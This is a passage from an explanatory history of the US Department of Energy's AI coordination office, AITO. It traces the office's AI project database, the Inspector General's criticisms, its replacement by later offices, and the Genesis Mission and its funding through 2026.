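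AITO's largest product was the AI Exchange (AIX), its database of DOE's AI projects. *Management Challenges at the Department of Energy* (2023), a yearly report by the department's Office of Inspector General, states that the AIX held over 1,800 projects by November 2023. It also held more than 530 use cases, or particular applications of AI, of which DOE had released more than 180 to the public. Some of the growth must reflect the spread of AI itself. The AIX was meant to help laboratories reuse each other's tools and drop duplicate projects, but the report's AI chapter gives no example of a laboratory doing either because of it.

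The watchdog's report from two years earlier, *Management Challenges at the Department of Energy* (2021), explains how the AIX began. In November 2019, AITO presented what it knew about DOE's AI work to a committee of the department's research leaders. It estimated AI spending at $161.9 million for fiscal 2020, excluding work that the laboratories funded from their own discretionary research money or with outside partners. It had also found almost 300 projects, which it thought were about half of the total. Following the committee's guidance, AITO then built the AIX to get a complete picture.

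Two months after the founding, the people in charge of DOE's research did not have a full list of its AI projects, which is better evidence that the office was needed than anything Perry said in public. The Deputy Secretary had set up the committee to coordinate research priorities, but it no longer existed by November 2021, so AITO could no longer use it to raise overlaps with officials who could address them.

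### The Inspector General's criticisms

The 2021 report on challenges for fiscal 2022 also describes Perry's secretarial order creating AITO. The order made the office a "central point of coordination", as the public announcement had suggested. It also gave AITO the less publicised tasks of supporting DOE's national security platforms and strengthening the department's role as the federal agency responsible for working with the energy industry on security.

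The inspectors credited AITO with the AIX but called DOE's investment in AI "largely uncoordinated" and "balkanized". Program offices paid for AI out of general research budgets, where it competed with quantum computing and exascale machines. The inspectors worried that DOE would miss chances to combine its resources, and thought fixing this would require money for AITO's staff.

A year later, *Management Challenges at the Department of Energy* (2022) gave AITO much more credit. The office had announced an AI Advancement Council to coordinate research priorities, and had led the writing of an AI strategy for fiscal 2022 to 2025 with 15 program offices and 11 laboratories. It was also guiding DOE's compliance with a December 2020 executive order on trustworthy AI in government. The inspectors were too generous in citing the Exascale Computing Project as an example of the collaborations AITO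 had helped to form, because DOE was already requesting hundreds of millions of dollars for exascale computing before AITO existed.

The criticism in 2022 was nearly the same as before, with "largely fragmented" replacing "largely uncoordinated". Much of the surrounding passage is also unchanged, so it is hard to tell whether the inspectors looked again and found the same problem or just updated the previous year's text. They again asked for more resources for AITO.

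The 2023 report, for fiscal 2024, was more critical. The inspectors found that progress in AI seemed specific to individual programs and sites, with "little enterprise level clarity" about the policies that should govern it across DOE. They wrote that the department lacked "a detailed roadmap" and that its broad goals made progress difficult to assess. These findings were awkward for AITO, which had led the writing of a multi-year strategy the year before. AITO had also left some of the newest work to others. In August 2023, the Office of the Chief Information Officer (OCIO), which runs DOE's information technology, published the department's guide to generative AI.

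None of the three AI chapters includes a reply from the department, but the inspectors prepared the 2021 and 2022 reports in coordination with DOE officials. That may be why the lists of AITO's achievements read as though the office had supplied them.

### What could explain the scattered work

The inspectors audited DOE's AI work as a whole. They did not test what would have happened if AITO had been larger or had reported to the Secretary, so their findings cannot separate the effects of the office's limited resources from those of its placement or the laboratories' independence.

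Some of what the auditors criticised was also outside AITO's control. Congress had told DOE to keep its AI programs in the program offices, so it was partly responsible for spreading the money. That decision was defensible, since a fossil energy office probably knows more about using AI in a power plant than a coordinator does. The lack of common standards is a stronger criticism of AITO, because writing standards takes few people and no research budget, though AITO could not have made anyone follow them.

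Other parts of the 2023 report suggest that the laboratories' independence was a large part of the problem. DOE's Office of the Chief Information Officer had broad responsibilities for cybersecurity, but some site officials resisted its efforts as "unfunded mandates" and preferred local solutions. In March 2022, the department's inspectors requested payroll records that they believed ten contractors at five DOE sites were obliged to provide. The contractors indicated that they would refuse, the department did not press them for over a year, and by mid-November 2023 only one had delivered the records. Given this resistance, AITO was unlikely to get far by asking laboratories to change their research.

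The comparison is inexact because payroll records can lead to a fraud investigation, while an entry in the AIX might bring a laboratory a new collaborator. The growth of the AIX suggests that laboratories were willing to share information when they had little to lose. They had much less reason to accept common rules or give up a project.

### How the office closed

In its November 2023 report, the OIG wrote that DOE planned to move AITO into the Office of Science during fiscal 2024 and add staff. The move would have brought the coordinators closer to the largest civilian AI budget, but it might have made them look less neutral to the energy offices and NNSA.

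DOE did not carry out the plan in that form. On 30 October, President Joe Biden had signed Executive Order 14110 on AI. According to the presentation *DOE's Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies* (Department of Energy, 2024), the order directed DOE to "establish an office" to coordinate AI and other emerging technologies across its programs and all 17 laboratories. Trump's 2019 order had no such requirement. DOE announced the new Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies (CET) in the week before 18 December, as Taylor (2023) reported in *DOE Launches Critical and Emerging Technology Office*. Its director, Helena Fu, also became DOE's chief AI officer, a position Biden's order required.

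Shortly afterwards, a DOE spokesperson confirmed that the department had dissolved AITO, according to FedScoop's *Energy Artificial Intelligence and Technology Office’s work transferred to other agency subgroups*. AITO had lasted a little over four years. Much of its work went to the Office of Science and the OCIO, where a deputy chief information officer, Bridget Carper, became the official responsible for trustworthy AI. CET took over coordinating AI across the department.

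The spokesperson said that the growth of AI "calls for a dedicated, cross-departmental effort" and that Biden had directed DOE to create an office. But DOE already had a coordinating office, and the statement doesn't explain why the department closed AITO instead of enlarging it and adding the other technologies to its remit. DOE may have wanted a new office to show clearly that it had followed the order, or officials may have shared the inspectors' doubts about AITO, although the spokesperson did not criticise it.

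DOE nevertheless kept most of Perry's idea. Fu told The Hill, in *Managing emerging technology at the Energy Department*, that her office would set a vision and coordinate but not do research itself. DOE repeated this arrangement immediately, which suggests it saw some value in coordination without a research budget, although Biden's order left it little choice about having a coordinator. CET had a wider remit than AITO, covering biotechnology, quantum computing and semiconductors as well as AI. Its director's second job also gave her a government-wide title that AITO's directors had lacked.

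### The web page of 2025

AITO seemed to reappear in 2025, when the Department of Energy's web page *Artificial Intelligence & Technology Office* listed a new mission for it, which was to establish a "Scientific Superintelligence (SSI) Lab". The lab would train foundation models, large AI models adaptable to many tasks, on data gathered from the 17 national laboratories. It would also explore "self-driving" laboratories, where AI chooses the experiments and machines carry them out. The page listed a team of four under Ritankar Das, an entrepreneur who had recently joined DOE as its chief technology officer for AI.

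This was a very different office from Perry's coordinating hub, because the new team proposed to build AI systems itself.

DOE probably never revived the office formally. The office's web page looks unfinished, with "The Office of Placeholder" in its contact details and the mailing address of the energy efficiency office. The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (September 2025) lists CET but not AITO among the parts of DOE working on AI. The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence Compliance Plan* (October 2025), written by the chief AI officer, CET and the OCIO, does not mention AITO. The office is also missing from the organisation charts that the Department of Energy (2025) issued on 17 and 20 November.

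Two charts, a strategy and a governance plan all omit the AI office, which suggests that it was not a working office. The absence of a public announcement is weaker evidence, because a Secretary can create an office with a brief internal order. The most likely explanation is that a small team used the old office's name and web page for a new project.

The team's ideas did better than the office. A presidential initiative that November included combined laboratory data, scientific foundation models and robotic experiments, though no published document credits the team for them. By October 2026, DOE was describing awards under that initiative as advancing "Super Intelligence" for science (Department of Energy, 2026).

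### Who coordinates DOE's AI work now

DOE's October 2025 compliance plan put coordination at a higher level than AITO had reached. It describes an AI Governance Board chaired by the Deputy Secretary, with the chief AI officer as vice-chair. The board can settle policy disputes between offices and recommend a joint AI budget. The chair's rank matters because the Secretary can give his deputy authority over NNSA, which AITO never had. But the board has to meet only once a year, so its staff and working groups do most of the work.

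The plan also requires every part of DOE to respond to a yearly OCIO inventory of AI use cases, whereas AITO had relied on voluntary cooperation for the AIX. The plan describes several ways for staff to share AI tools, including a software catalogue and a database of laboratory inventions, but the AIX is not among them.

A month later, the department reorganised again. CET became the Office of Strategy and Technology Roadmaps, according to the American Institute of Physics, and a new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum joined it under the Under Secretary for Science, Darío Gil. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) says the new office's job is to lead and coordinate DOE's development of AI and advanced supercomputers. Gil also oversees the Office of Science and the 13 non-defense laboratories. DOE did not respond when FedScoop asked what several of the new offices would do (*Energy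 restructure includes fusion, AI and quantum offices*). It's unclear which of them inherited CET's work for the Governance Board.

On 24 November 2025, four days after DOE updated the chart, Trump signed *Executive Order 14363* (2025), which launched the Genesis Mission, a national effort to speed up scientific discovery with AI. The order gives DOE a much clearer mandate than Executive Order 13859 did.

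| Point of comparison | 2019 order | 2025 order |
|---|---|---|
| The Energy Secretary's task | give AI priority in allocating computing, "to the extent appropriate", along with five other agency heads | carry out the Mission within DOE, and build and run its computing platform |
| Person in charge at DOE | no provision | the Secretary, who may appoint a senior official to run it day to day |
| Deadlines addressed to the Energy Secretary by title | none | five, between 60 and 270 days, and a yearly report to the President |
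| Coordination between agencies | a White House committee | the President's science adviser |
| New money | none | none |

The 2025 order is much more of a mandate than the instruction about computer time that Perry called one in 2019. It makes the Secretary responsible for a specific platform and sets dates for building it. It requires the Secretary to try to demonstrate the platform on at least one scientific challenge within 270 days, subject to funding.

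Like the 2019 order, the 2025 order does not require a new office. Energy Secretary Chris Wright put Gil in charge of the Mission on the day Trump signed the order, as the department announced in *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (Department of Energy, 2025). Gil was still leading it in November 2026, so the main coordinator of DOE's scientific AI work holds the post to which AITO first reported. DOE has kept the function roughly where Perry put it, but the coordinator now also controls much of the research. Outside the Mission, the OCIO still handles much of DOE's own use of AI.

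### What remained unsettled in 2026

Three weeks after the order, *Management Challenges at the Department of Energy* (Department of Energy Office of Inspector General, 2025) stated that DOE "should establish a comprehensive governance framework" for AI. It also called for a shared data catalogue and common standards. MeriTalk reported this as a finding that DOE "lacks" such a framework, a reasonable reading but stronger than the original.

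Parts of the report were out of date when it appeared. An official had told the inspectors that DOE was still developing its AI strategy and compliance plan, although the department had finished both by October. The report is therefore little help in judging whether the new Governance Board was working. DOE largely agreed with its critics about data, and in the compliance plan it described its data sources as fragmented and inconsistent in quality. Perry had founded the office six years earlier partly to improve access to the department's data.

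In May 2026 the accounting firm KPMG completed an audit for the OIG, *The Department of Energy’s Cybersecurity and Information Technology Governance Program* (Department of Energy Office of Inspector General, 2026). KPMG identified eight areas for improvement and made 11 recommendations, ExecutiveGov reported. The audit covered information technology in general and is only indirect evidence about AI, but it suggests that such a scattered department remained difficult to govern.

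The administration also wanted to give the new coordinators far more money than AITO ever had. For fiscal 2027 it requested $1.2 billion for the Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum, 480 times AITO's first appropriation. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, explains in *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission* that the money would support the Mission and help build AI supercomputers. That budget would make the office a major research funder as well as a coordinator.

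*1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that both chambers of Congress rejected the request. A Senate draft from November would instead allow about $467.8 million for Genesis work across three DOE offices. At the start of December 2026, Congress had not passed a final budget, and DOE was operating at the previous year's funding levels under a temporary measure due to expire on 11 December. Congress had also given AITO less than the administration wanted for 2021.

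Gil told Wilkinson that funding was limiting the Mission. He has also denied reports that his office is diverting research money to the Mission (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). AITO could hardly have faced that accusation, because it had no control over other offices' research money.
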